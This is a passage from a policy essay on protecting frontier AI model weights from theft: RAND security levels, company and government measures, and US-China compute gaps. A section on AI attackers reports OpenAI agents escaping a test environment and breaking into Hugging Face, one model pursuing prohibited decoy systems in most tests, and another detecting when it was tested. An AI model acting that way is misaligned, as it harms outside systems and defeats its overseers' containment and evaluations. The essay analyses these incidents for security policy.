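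Physical security has to cover that gap. SL3 requires every route to the machines to pass through at least two locked entrances or staffed checkpoints. SL4 bans phones and laptops near the protected system. SL5 forbids anyone from working there alone and requires staff to inspect the equipment frequently for hidden devices.

Vetting is meant to reduce the risk of theft by insiders. SL3 includes background checks for all employees and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. Colleagues may also notice warning signs. RAND cites an American defence study of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, which found that people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40 per cent of them. SL4 borrows from the programme that screens people who handle American nuclear weapons, and it extends vetting to investors who might put pressure on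 the company.

RAND assumes that some of these defences will fail, so it asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold even if all the others fail. If an attacker had a 30 per cent chance of defeating any given layer, the chance of defeating two would be 9 per cent, and of defeating four less than 1 per cent. These figures apply only if the layers are independent. A single administrator with authority over several layers, or a flaw in software that they share, could defeat them all.

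### How far away is SL5?

In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers. It thought the missing measures might take about five years to develop and put in place, and doubted this would happen unless someone actively asked for it. It also expected companies to need help from the national security community to reach this level of security (SL5), for example in choosing trustworthy hardware suppliers.

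More recent work suggests that weights are easier to protect when running a finished model than when training one. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes SL5 sites that developers could build today with proven technology. They use data diodes, which let information travel in only one direction, and mathematical proofs that critical components behave as intended. The sites have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. They would not protect a model during training, when researchers keep changing the software, so a developer that moved its finished model into such a site could still have the weights stolen from the training cluster.

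*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into a set of requirements. Its 43 controls build on an existing American government catalogue and are meant to protect against the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. The standard starts with buildings, hardware and staff because those take longest to prepare. The SL5 Task Force (2026), which produced it, wants developers to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to do so. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force has more than 50 participants, including decision-makers from AI companies, data-centre operators and chip suppliers.

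The dates from different sources roughly agree. RAND's five-year estimate ends in 2029, and Thiergart (2025), in the May talk *Security*, hoped to give American companies the option of SL5 within three years. But the estimates come from a small community that shares RAND's definitions, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

SL5 could limit the size of training runs, because securing network connections between distant sites is still an unsolved problem. Developers may want to train a single model across several such sites, which must constantly exchange large amounts of data. If no connection is secure enough, they would have to carry the data on physical media, which could make such training impractical. The largest run would then have to fit in a single site. That would work a little like a compute cap, but a developer could raise the limit by building a bigger site.

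Official standards are at an earlier stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026) was still a draft for public comment in July. The agenda for a NIST (2026) workshop that month included talks on an SL3 standard from RAND, the SL5 standard and a separate framework from a government AI centre. Standards written for ordinary data centres do not transfer easily to AI clusters. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that common monitoring methods may not handle the volume of data moving through a cluster. Operators may also hesitate to shut down a cluster after a suspected break-in, because lost computing time is expensive.

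### What developers say they have done

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. It describes more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. Two people must authorise access to the weights, and employees' computers run only approved software. The company also introduced what it called preliminary limits on outgoing data. RAND's benchmarks do not require such limits on every connection until SL4, so Anthropic may have gone beyond SL3 here, depending on how tight its limits are.

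Anthropic's report on the standard allows the company to change these measures, or to turn them off for a model that turns out not to need them. Weak security also no longer automatically obliges Anthropic to stop training, because the 2026 rewrite of its scaling policy dropped the pledge to pause.

OpenAI tightened its rules around Astra, the model it had found to be extremely good at hacking. The new measures included isolated test environments, restricted network access, more monitoring and stronger encryption of the weights, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI paused any work with Astra that did not comply. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI then classified the model as Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, and it released the model two days later. The measures overlap with RAND's lists for SL3 and SL4,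 but an outsider cannot tell from their names how strict they are. In an earlier post on its research systems, OpenAI also described multi-party approval and said that exceptions were sometimes vital for research to continue, with other safeguards to compensate.

All of this comes from the companies. Outside assessments are gloomier, although they mostly apply a higher standard. In 2025 TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* described a study by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which concluded that neither data centres nor AI companies could stop state-level attackers from stealing weights. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the policy institute IAPS, finds that the data centres now being built are not on track to be secure against advanced states. These conclusions are compatible with Anthropic's claim, which mainly concerns non-state attackers.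 A more basic problem is that practice can lag behind policy. Thiergart said in 2025 that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upwards.

### When the attacker is an AI

RAND's scale partly reflects how scarce hacking skill is. State hackers have more "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about, than criminals do. Capable models may make that skill less scarce. OpenAI classifies a model as Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit such flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A criminal group with such a model could attack with some of the skill of a state, so a developer's SL3 security might become inadequate even if its defenses stayed the same.

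IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme, also predicts that AI will strengthen attackers with fewer resources. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first, and The National CIO Review's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches 'Critical' Cybersecurity Level* reports that OpenAI planned to widen access through a programme for defensive security. Hacking skill also does not give a gang the means to infiltrate a chip supplier or place a spy in a company. AI may therefore narrow the gap between criminals and states in ordinary hacking but leave much of it in place elsewhere.

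The attacker may now also be an AI agent that the developer itself is running. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Fortune (2026), the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated. An outside thief must first get into a cluster, whereas an agent starts there, often with permission to run code and use tools. Background checks don't stop an agent. Isolation and limits on outgoing data work against both agents and outside thieves, as long as they also cover the machines that agents run on.

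For SL4, RAND had recommended that developers test their isolation by running software that tries to copy itself and contact the internet from inside the protected system. The Hugging Face incident was an unplanned test of this kind, although it tested an evaluation environment rather than the place where OpenAI stored its weights.

Afterwards OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools to reach the internet. It restored limited code execution fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining work case by case and required stronger isolation. OpenAI says that meeting the new standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The National CIO Review reports that the company also tested whether its models would go after prohibited decoy systems when a task was difficult. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of comparable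 tests without the safeguards used in production, while Astra stayed within its task. Astra's result is weaker evidence of safety because it could often detect in other safety tests that it was being tested.

### The dispute over timing

In *The Checklist*, Bowman leaves protection against the most sophisticated state attacks until models are broadly superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that developers need protection against the most capable states earlier, once AI greatly speeds up AI research. He means protection that would give China an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing to steal the weights over two years, even if the theft were among its top priorities. He considers this roughly equal to SL5 and thinks developers might need something stronger soon afterwards.

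The argument for the earlier date is that a state with plenty of chips could catch up with a single theft if the stolen model can speed up AI research, and then use it to keep building better models. Even Greenblatt's standard leaves a fair amount of risk. If three developers with comparable models each met it, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one theft in two years would be between 27 and 49 per cent.

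Bowman justifies the lower bar by the burden that stricter security would place on research and deployment, and the evidence for that burden is better now than when he wrote. OpenAI's delays came from measures well short of complete isolation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues find in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that protecting valuable research methods from highly capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting and restrictions on remote work and travel. A careful company that accepted all these measures could fall behind the frontier, leaving the most dangerous weights with a less careful developer. Developers can avoid part of the burden by reserving the strictest protection for a few models. Anthropic's restricted clusters for its most sensitive models are a step in that direction.

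Bowman's argument shows that early SL5 is expensive, but not that it is unnecessary. The timetable looks bad on Greenblatt's view, because developers could reach his trigger well before the SL5 standard's target of 2028 or 2029 if AI keeps speeding up its own development as Amodei described in September 2026. Bowman's schedule leaves more time, though perhaps only months.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who has tracked AI companies' safety commitments, claims that companies do not plan for security of this kind. Their published policies mostly support his claim. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommended about SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research, while Greenblatt wants security one level higher and at an earlier point. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is aimed mainly at non-state attackers. OpenAI released Astra, its first Critical model, without claiming that its security controls would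 stop a top-priority state operation.

Some of the companies' decision-makers are helping to write the SL5 standard, so the claim is too strong if it means that companies are doing nothing. But taking part does not commit a company to building anything, and the Task Force's promise of activation within six months depends on the buildings, chips and trained staff already being in place.

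## What help do developers need from governments?

Developers can build most of the defences against theft themselves. They need government help with the parts that depend on secret intelligence, legal authority or influence over suppliers. The United States has promised some of this help since July 2025. Its most forceful measure so far, a June 2026 order, dealt with who could use two of Anthropic's models and did little to prevent theft.

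### What a company cannot do for itself

A company sees only the attacks it detects on its own network. An intelligence agency may learn of an operation while the attackers are still planning it, for example from an intercepted message, and can tell the target which software or employee to watch. *Beyond Corporate Promises*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says this intelligence and the government's long experience of cybersecurity could help AI companies. A warning from a secret source is useful only if somebody at the company has clearance to read it and a secure way to receive it.

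Background checks have a similar limit, because an employer can check references and criminal records but cannot search intelligence files for an applicant's contacts with a foreign spy agency. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes two cases involving insiders. A former Google engineer was convicted in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China, and an OpenAI engineer was arrested that October after prosecutors accused him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room.

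Government experts could also test a developer's defences. Hired testers mostly know the methods that circulate in the security industry, while state hackers have some that nobody else has seen. But an agency may hesitate to use its best methods, because the company would then fix the flaws that the agency relies on for its own spying.

Supply chains are harder still to secure, since a company can inspect a chip on arrival but has little power to investigate the factory that made it. IAPS (2025) wanted the federal government to use its unique authorities to protect AI supply chains against theft and tampering. Governments also influence where developers build data centres. In a submission to the White House, Anthropic (2025) predicted that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027. It warned that developers who moved abroad to find electricity could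 expose their weights to theft or to coercion by foreign powers. Approving power lines in the United States can therefore also help protect weights.

A company can dismiss a thief and sue, but only a government can arrest people or impose sanctions on a foreign state. That threat will not deter a state that expects to remain undetected, or that values the model more than it fears the sanctions.

### Why companies may spend too little

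IFP (2025) argues that the industry invests too little in security against states, and calls this "a clear market failure". Companies underinvest because they pay for the security while much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. Suppose stronger protection costs a company $2 billion and lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. If a theft would cost the company $10 billion, the protection saves it $1 billion on average and isn't worth buying. But if the same theft would cost the whole country $100 billion, the protection saves the country $10 billion on average, so the country should want the company to buy it.

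Developers have real incentives to invest in security, but those incentives reflect only the losses they would bear themselves. Opponents of regulation argue that the incentives are already strong, because firms do not want China to dominate AI either. War on the Rocks (2025) reports this view but objects that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build, while models advance in months.

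A government could close the gap by paying for security or requiring it. RAND studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to look for approaches that might suit AI developers. It cautions that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and keep small firms out of the market.

### What developers asked for and what they got

In March 2025, Anthropic asked for help with most of these needs. It wanted classified and unclassified channels for sharing threat information with intelligence agencies, and faster security clearances for industry staff. It asked NIST for security standards for AI clusters and for confidential computing. It also proposed that the government reward better security when buying AI systems, and study what controlling and securing highly agentic models might eventually require.

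The company linked these requests to export controls on chips. The controls were meant to deny computing power to a rival, but a stolen model would give the rival the results of that computation, so one theft could undo much of the controls' effect. Anthropic also asked for export restrictions on "certain model weights", a request that looks different after the events of June 2026.

According to the law firm Steptoe's *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, the plan the White House published in July 2025 promised collaboration to "enable the private sector to actively protect AI innovations" from risks including hackers and insiders. The plan also called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence use. It left commercial developers responsible for their own clusters, though it offered them assistance. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* welcomed the security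 coordination and noted that many of the recommendations reflected Anthropic's submission.

Progress on the details has been slow. NIST's security analysis for AI data centres was still a draft in July 2026, sixteen months after Anthropic asked for standards.

Congress has concentrated on punishment, mainly for distillation. In April 2026, The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* described a bill that would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that distil American models without permission, and consider sanctions against them. The bill and an accompanying committee report both encouraged a centre for sharing information about such attempts. A joint report by House committees, published in November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), is mainly about the spread of Chinese open-weight models in the American economy, but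 it also recommends sharing information about threats, strengthening defences and penalising "illicit extraction". An information-sharing centre could also help developers defend against weight theft, but penalties for distillation would not.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds little on weight security. Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. The passages in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* do not mention the theft of weights. The clause on hacking commits companies to ensure that their own models do not break into other people's systems, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains.

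Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. After its first meeting Clayton called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" that companies and the government must guard against, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The force set up committees on incident reporting, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. Putting an intelligence chief in charge may make it easier to warn companies about planned attacks, but the force has so far announced no programme for this.

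Some want the government to do more than assist developers. In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) argue that Washington should treat the labs' security as its own responsibility, not "a private business decision".

### How many thefts are known?

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to gain illegal access to the companies' model weights, and for details of their defences. As a member of the minority party, he could not compel them to answer. Reuters, which saw the letters, reported that the companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans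 l'IA*).

Alper adds that few cases of stolen weights are publicly known, while there are many reports of distillation by Chinese companies. The two insider cases above concern documents and an alleged attempt to record conversations, not stolen weights.

This is weak evidence that the weights are safe, since states hide such thefts and a victim that notices one may not want its customers to know. Suppose somebody starts out thinking it equally likely that a state has or has not stolen a leading model, and expects that only one such theft in five would have become public by now. After hearing of no theft, the chance that one has happened is:

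(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent

The silence lowers the estimate only from 50 to 44 per cent. The starting figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever most thefts stay hidden. The distillation reports are slightly more reassuring, because a company that already had the weights would have less need to distil the model. But a foreign intelligence service might not share a stolen model with its country's companies. Past safety is also weak evidence of future safety, since models that can speed up AI research are much more valuable to steal than earlier ones.

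Khanna's questions would therefore be worth answering even if every company reported no known thefts, because the replies could show how many attempts the companies detect and how closely they look. Mandatory reporting would be more reliable, and MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* says that Clayton's force is considering it for AI incidents. Clayton's examples are of models that hack other people's systems, so it isn't clear that the rules would cover attempts to steal weights.

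### The June 2026 order

A government that treats models as national security assets may also decide who can use them. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

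The apparent trigger was a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards), not a theft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic shuts down Mythos access after sweeping U.S. order* (2026), Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a commercial model, and that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) also mentions a claim that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it, but this comes from a single source, and Anthropic says nobody raised the issue with it.

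On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. The worldwide outage lasted 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Another developer then released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and gave the government the partners' names.

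Anthropic had asked for export restrictions on some weights in 2025. Commerce's June order went further by treating access to a model as an export even though the weights stayed where they were, a legal position Mondaq calls novel. A rule against sending weights abroad directly supports weight security, but extending it to model access gives the government control over who a company's customers can be. The order shows how easily officials can take that step, and Commerce issued it by letter, without giving the public or other companies a chance to comment.

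### Fewer and more powerful projects

State protection may also concentrate power. The strictest security is expensive, and a government has a limited number of cleared staff and expert testers, so it will probably protect a few large projects first. If it then requires the same security of everyone, smaller developers may have to stop building frontier models. Fewer sites would be easier to guard and inspect, but a few executives and officials would control the most capable models.

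Secrecy makes that control harder to check. At a classified site, the outside evaluators that Amodei wants would need clearances, which the government could refuse. The government also wants to use the models itself. Mondaq's *License To Model* recounts that the government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company tried to limit uses of its technology, including mass domestic surveillance and fully automated killing. The argument for substitution would then have to assume the same things about the government as it does about the company that holds the weights.

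People usually reply that theft by a rival state would be worse. Khanna warned in his letters that China could erase America's lead by stealing one advanced model, and that a hostile group with stolen weights could endanger all of humanity. The reply has some merit. A thief gets a copy while the original stays where it was, so the dangers of a powerful American government remain. Americans also have some protection against their own government. Anthropic won a court order blocking a ban on government use of its technology, but no court could restrain a foreign intelligence service with a stolen copy.

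But the reply justifies only help that makes theft less likely. Intelligence warnings, clearances and standards do that and leave the company free to choose its customers. Restrictions on legitimate users need a separate justification, such as the risk of misuse or distillation. Supporters of state protection could accept the help and still oppose the restrictions, although a company that depends on the government for its security may find it hard to refuse them.

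### Would the same government limit its own developers?

So far American officials have favoured protection and opposed limits on development. Clayton rejected a pause on more advanced models in September 2026. He argued that backing away while other countries went ahead would be unwise, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. In October he said he wanted the government informed but did not want it "holding people back". Trump has argued that a slowdown could help Chinese firms, and at the United Nations he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI.

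These officials are willing to regulate in other ways. The June order took two models off the market, and the September accord says it may make sense to turn its commitments into law. But the order restricted the use of finished models, and neither measure limits how much compute a company may use to train its next one. Clayton's force has until the start of February 2027 to make recommendations, and its charter warns against overregulation.

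The officials want to guard weights to keep America's lead, and they oppose a slowdown because it might give that lead away. While they hold this view, better security will not make them more willing to support a cap, but it could make one easier to accept later. A government that trusted its defences would have less reason to fear that a rival would steal the best American model during a pause, and the intelligence on foreign AI projects that Anthropic requested would also help detect cheating. The United States guarded its nuclear weapon designs throughout the Cold War and still agreed with the Soviet Union to limit missiles.

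## Who else could train a frontier model without stealing one?

About ten companies can train a model that is among the best or less than a year behind. Half of them are American, so a developer that secures its weights in California still has several domestic rivals that can build an equivalent model. Chinese developers trail by roughly half a year. Anthropic and others who set no cap on American training rely on export controls to keep China behind, which amounts to limiting compute for one country.

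### Counting the developers

The count depends on how close to the frontier a developer has to be. This count includes the best-resourced frontier developers and any other company whose models have matched the capabilities the world's best model had less than a year earlier.

Five American companies have the resources to train a frontier model: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Analysts compare their computing power in H100-equivalents because newer chips are much more powerful than the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic at probably more than one million.

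Judging by their models, four Chinese companies could train a frontier model themselves. Between July and December 2025, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek each released a model that scored about 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. OpenAI had reached that level in April, according to Epoch AI. The fourth is Zhipu. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 model took first place in a global ranking for agentic coding. ByteDance and Tencent may also be capable, since both can afford to rent large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad.

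Elsewhere, Mistral in France is the obvious candidate. Its Medium 3 model, released in May 2025, scored about the same on Epoch's index as a Claude model released six and a half months earlier, although the margin of error was wide. A matching score also doesn't prove that a company could have reached that level independently, because some developers distil their rivals' models.

A stricter criterion would count only developers that have set the record on Epoch's index. This excludes the Chinese companies, because every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, but it leaves more than one American company. Between 18 November and 11 December 2025, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a model, and the margins of error around the three scores overlapped. Even if one of them had protected its weights perfectly, the other two would still have had models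 about as capable.

Export controls would not have slowed those two companies either, because American companies can buy chips freely at home. So the premise that few others can train an equivalent model soon is false for domestic rivals.

### Where the chips are

The premise is more plausible for China, because most AI chips are in the United States. According to an analysis of customs records and Chinese chip production summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

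Other estimates are higher. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice about global problems, says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, but it is unclear what that figure includes. It lies between Epoch's ratio for chips accumulated since 2022 and the ratio for new production (Nvidia alone will make about 26 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026). Anthropic cites an estimate of 11 to 1, but only for a future in which the United States tightens its restrictions. The Chinese side of any such ratio is uncertain. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds because they cover only verified systems and China reveals little about its computing infrastructure.

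China makes few AI chips of its own. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce about 1.5 million in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Those chips will provide 880,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, against 23 million from Nvidia's. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply data fast enough to keep it working. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China's whole domestic supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

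Smugglers also bring in finished chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China this way by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. Epoch made one estimate by adding up the diverted chips reported in indictments and news stories, assuming that about three quarters of such cases go undetected. It made another by multiplying the number of sellers on the Chinese grey market by their typical volumes. The medians were similar, at 530,000 and 700,000, but the plausible range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

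Rented chips are the largest unknown. American law restricts the sale of chips to China but not remote access to chips in other countries, so Chinese companies can legally train models in a data centre abroad. 80,000 Hours reports that four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to fly home with the finished model.

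*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between about 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The higher figure is a ceiling, not a likely value, but it is more than four times the roughly 2 million H100-equivalents in China at the end of 2025. So a ratio based on where chips are located could greatly overstate the American advantage.

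### What one training run needs

A ratio between countries does not show whether China can train a particular model, because one training run uses only a small part of a country's chips. Epoch's table lists a speculative estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Suppose that a Chinese project gathered 200,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the country's total at the end of 2025. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. If the project achieved 30 per cent of that speed:

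training time = 5 × 10^26 ÷ (200,000 × 10^15 × 0.3) ≈ 8.3 million seconds, or about 96 days

China as a whole therefore had enough chips to repeat such a run several times a year. xAI itself had only about 3 per cent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, roughly as much as smugglers had brought into China. But China's chips are spread among many companies, and most of the chips are being used for other work. The Chinese government could pool them if it cared enough about one model.

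The chips also have to work together. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Under the same assumptions, the Grok 4 run would take about eight months there, and probably longer in practice because Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times Horinger's computing power.

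That gap is likely to grow. Epoch AI has found that the record for the most computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and it projects that Horinger will reach only 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. If both trends hold, Horinger will have less than 3 per cent of the record holder's power by then. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) also finds that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, so a cluster that could train last year's leading model may be too small for the next one.

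However, a follower may need less compute than the leader used. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, less than a hundredth of the estimate for Grok 4, but scored only about two points lower on Epoch's index. Better methods and distillation could both have contributed.

The chip shortage limits Chinese companies more in the work around the main training run than in the run itself. Researchers need chips to test ideas, most of which fail, and a company needs many more to serve its customers. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A developer with less compute can still train a strong model, but it can run fewer experiments to learn how to train a better one.

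### How far behind are the followers?

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that the best open-weight models from any country have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

Part of the difference comes from the lenient test behind the open-weight figure. Epoch repeatedly resampled the benchmark results and recalculated every model's score. It treated an open-weight model as level with an older closed model if the open one scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* gives a lag of six months under a stricter test based on the open model's central score.

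That is close to the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours reports for China's best models across dozens of tests. The UK AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks alone. Those tasks measure one dangerous capability better than a general index does, but a developer could be close behind in hacking and much further behind in biology.

Some comparisons measure the gap in test scores instead of months. Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Bloomberg Intelligence later called a 6 per cent gap a record low, after an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. These percentages depend on how a test awards points. If both models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores will be close even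 if one is much better at harder work.

Benchmarks can also hide a longer lag because developers can train for well-known tests, so a model may do better on them than on unfamiliar tasks. A contributor points out in *How far behind are open models?* that Kimi K2 Thinking was level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's measure of how long a task AI agents can complete. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet more than eight months earlier, whereas Kimi trailed by about seven months on Epoch's index.

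Released models also do not show what companies have in private. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners in April 2026, and a developer that withholds its best model for several months has a longer lead than public scores suggest. Chinese developers may also be more advanced than their open-weight models suggest because, according to Anthropic, they have begun to keep their best models proprietary.

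All these measurements show the past lag, which is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* A plan that relies on secure weights depends instead on catch-up time, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did. If followers are speeding up, the past lag overstates how long they will take to catch up. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up?* finds that open models take half as long to catch up in each new generation, although that result depends on which tests and models SemiAnalysis chose.

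A lag of about six months gives defenders some time to repair vulnerable software, and each new model can bring another head start. But six months is a short time to solve a hard safety problem, and SL5 will take years to build. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate that China would be about 13 months behind based on computing power alone, and attributes the smaller actual gap to distillation. So even stopping all copying might only double the lead.

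### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) sets out a plan for making the lead longer. It assumes transformative AI will have arrived by 2028 and describes how the world might look that year under two American policies.

In the favourable scenario, the United States and its allies have stopped most chip smuggling, closed the route through foreign data centres and tightened controls on chipmaking equipment. They have also curbed distillation and promoted exports of American AI. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing comparable until 2029 or 2030.

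In the unfavourable scenario, the loopholes stay open and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the gap by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap computing in poorer countries, where a slightly worse but much cheaper model is good enough.

Anthropic's evidence that China is short of chips is strong and mostly agrees with Epoch's. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's output of computing power at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. It also reports that executives at leading Chinese AI companies say a lack of chips is holding them back. To show that loopholes matter, it cites the prosecution of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others over $2.5 billion of servers, and reports that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models in Southeast Asia.

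The evidence for a lead of 12 to 24 months is thinner. The estimate of 13 months from compute alone makes the lower end believable, and the gap might widen if China lost its smuggled and rented chips. But the forecast holds only if American and allied governments enforce the rules well and Chinese developers find no other way around them. Anthropic would also benefit commercially from weaker Chinese competitors. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* notes that Anthropic's paper came out during Trump's visit to China, while Congress was debating export controls.

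Anthropic gives a safety reason for wanting a long lead. It argues that companies in a close race will release models sooner and test them less, and that governments will hesitate to regulate. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. A longer lead would give American companies time to be careful, but none of the paper's three policy recommendations requires them to use it that way.

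### A compute limit for other countries

The paper says that closing the loopholes would "lower China's compute ceiling", though it does not propose a compute cap. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security, had made the same argument to a Senate subcommittee five months earlier. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, he called advanced chips and the tools to make them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He asked for tighter controls on both and for limits on remote access to computing power.

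Export controls restrict compute less precisely than a cap on training does. A cap would limit the compute used in each run, while export controls reduce the number of chips in a country but don't restrict how its companies use them. China could still put a large share of its chips into one dangerous model.

This policy is in some tension with Amodei's preference for limiting capability rather than compute. If limits on inputs are easy to game, export controls should have the same problem, and smuggled and rented chips show that they do. Anthropic wants to close the loopholes, because it believes that even leaky controls have held China back. A supporter of a compute cap could make the same argument for a cap. The better argument for treating the two differently is that the United States can impose export controls without China's agreement, while a cap that binds both countries needs it.

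### Do export controls help China build its own supply?

A common objection to export controls is that they encourage China to stop depending on American technology. Companies that would otherwise buy Nvidia chips use inferior Chinese ones instead, which helps Huawei improve them. The analyst Paul Triolo, in an interview with AI Proem, argues that the controls have pushed China into a broad effort across chips, manufacturing tools, memory and software. Comparing one Huawei chip with one Nvidia chip would miss much of that effort. If he is right, the controls give the United States a lead now but make it harder to keep later.

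There are signs that Chinese developers are shifting to domestic chips. DeepSeek said it had optimised its V4 model for Huawei's chips, and the Chinese company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible. However, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of an earlier DeepSeek model.

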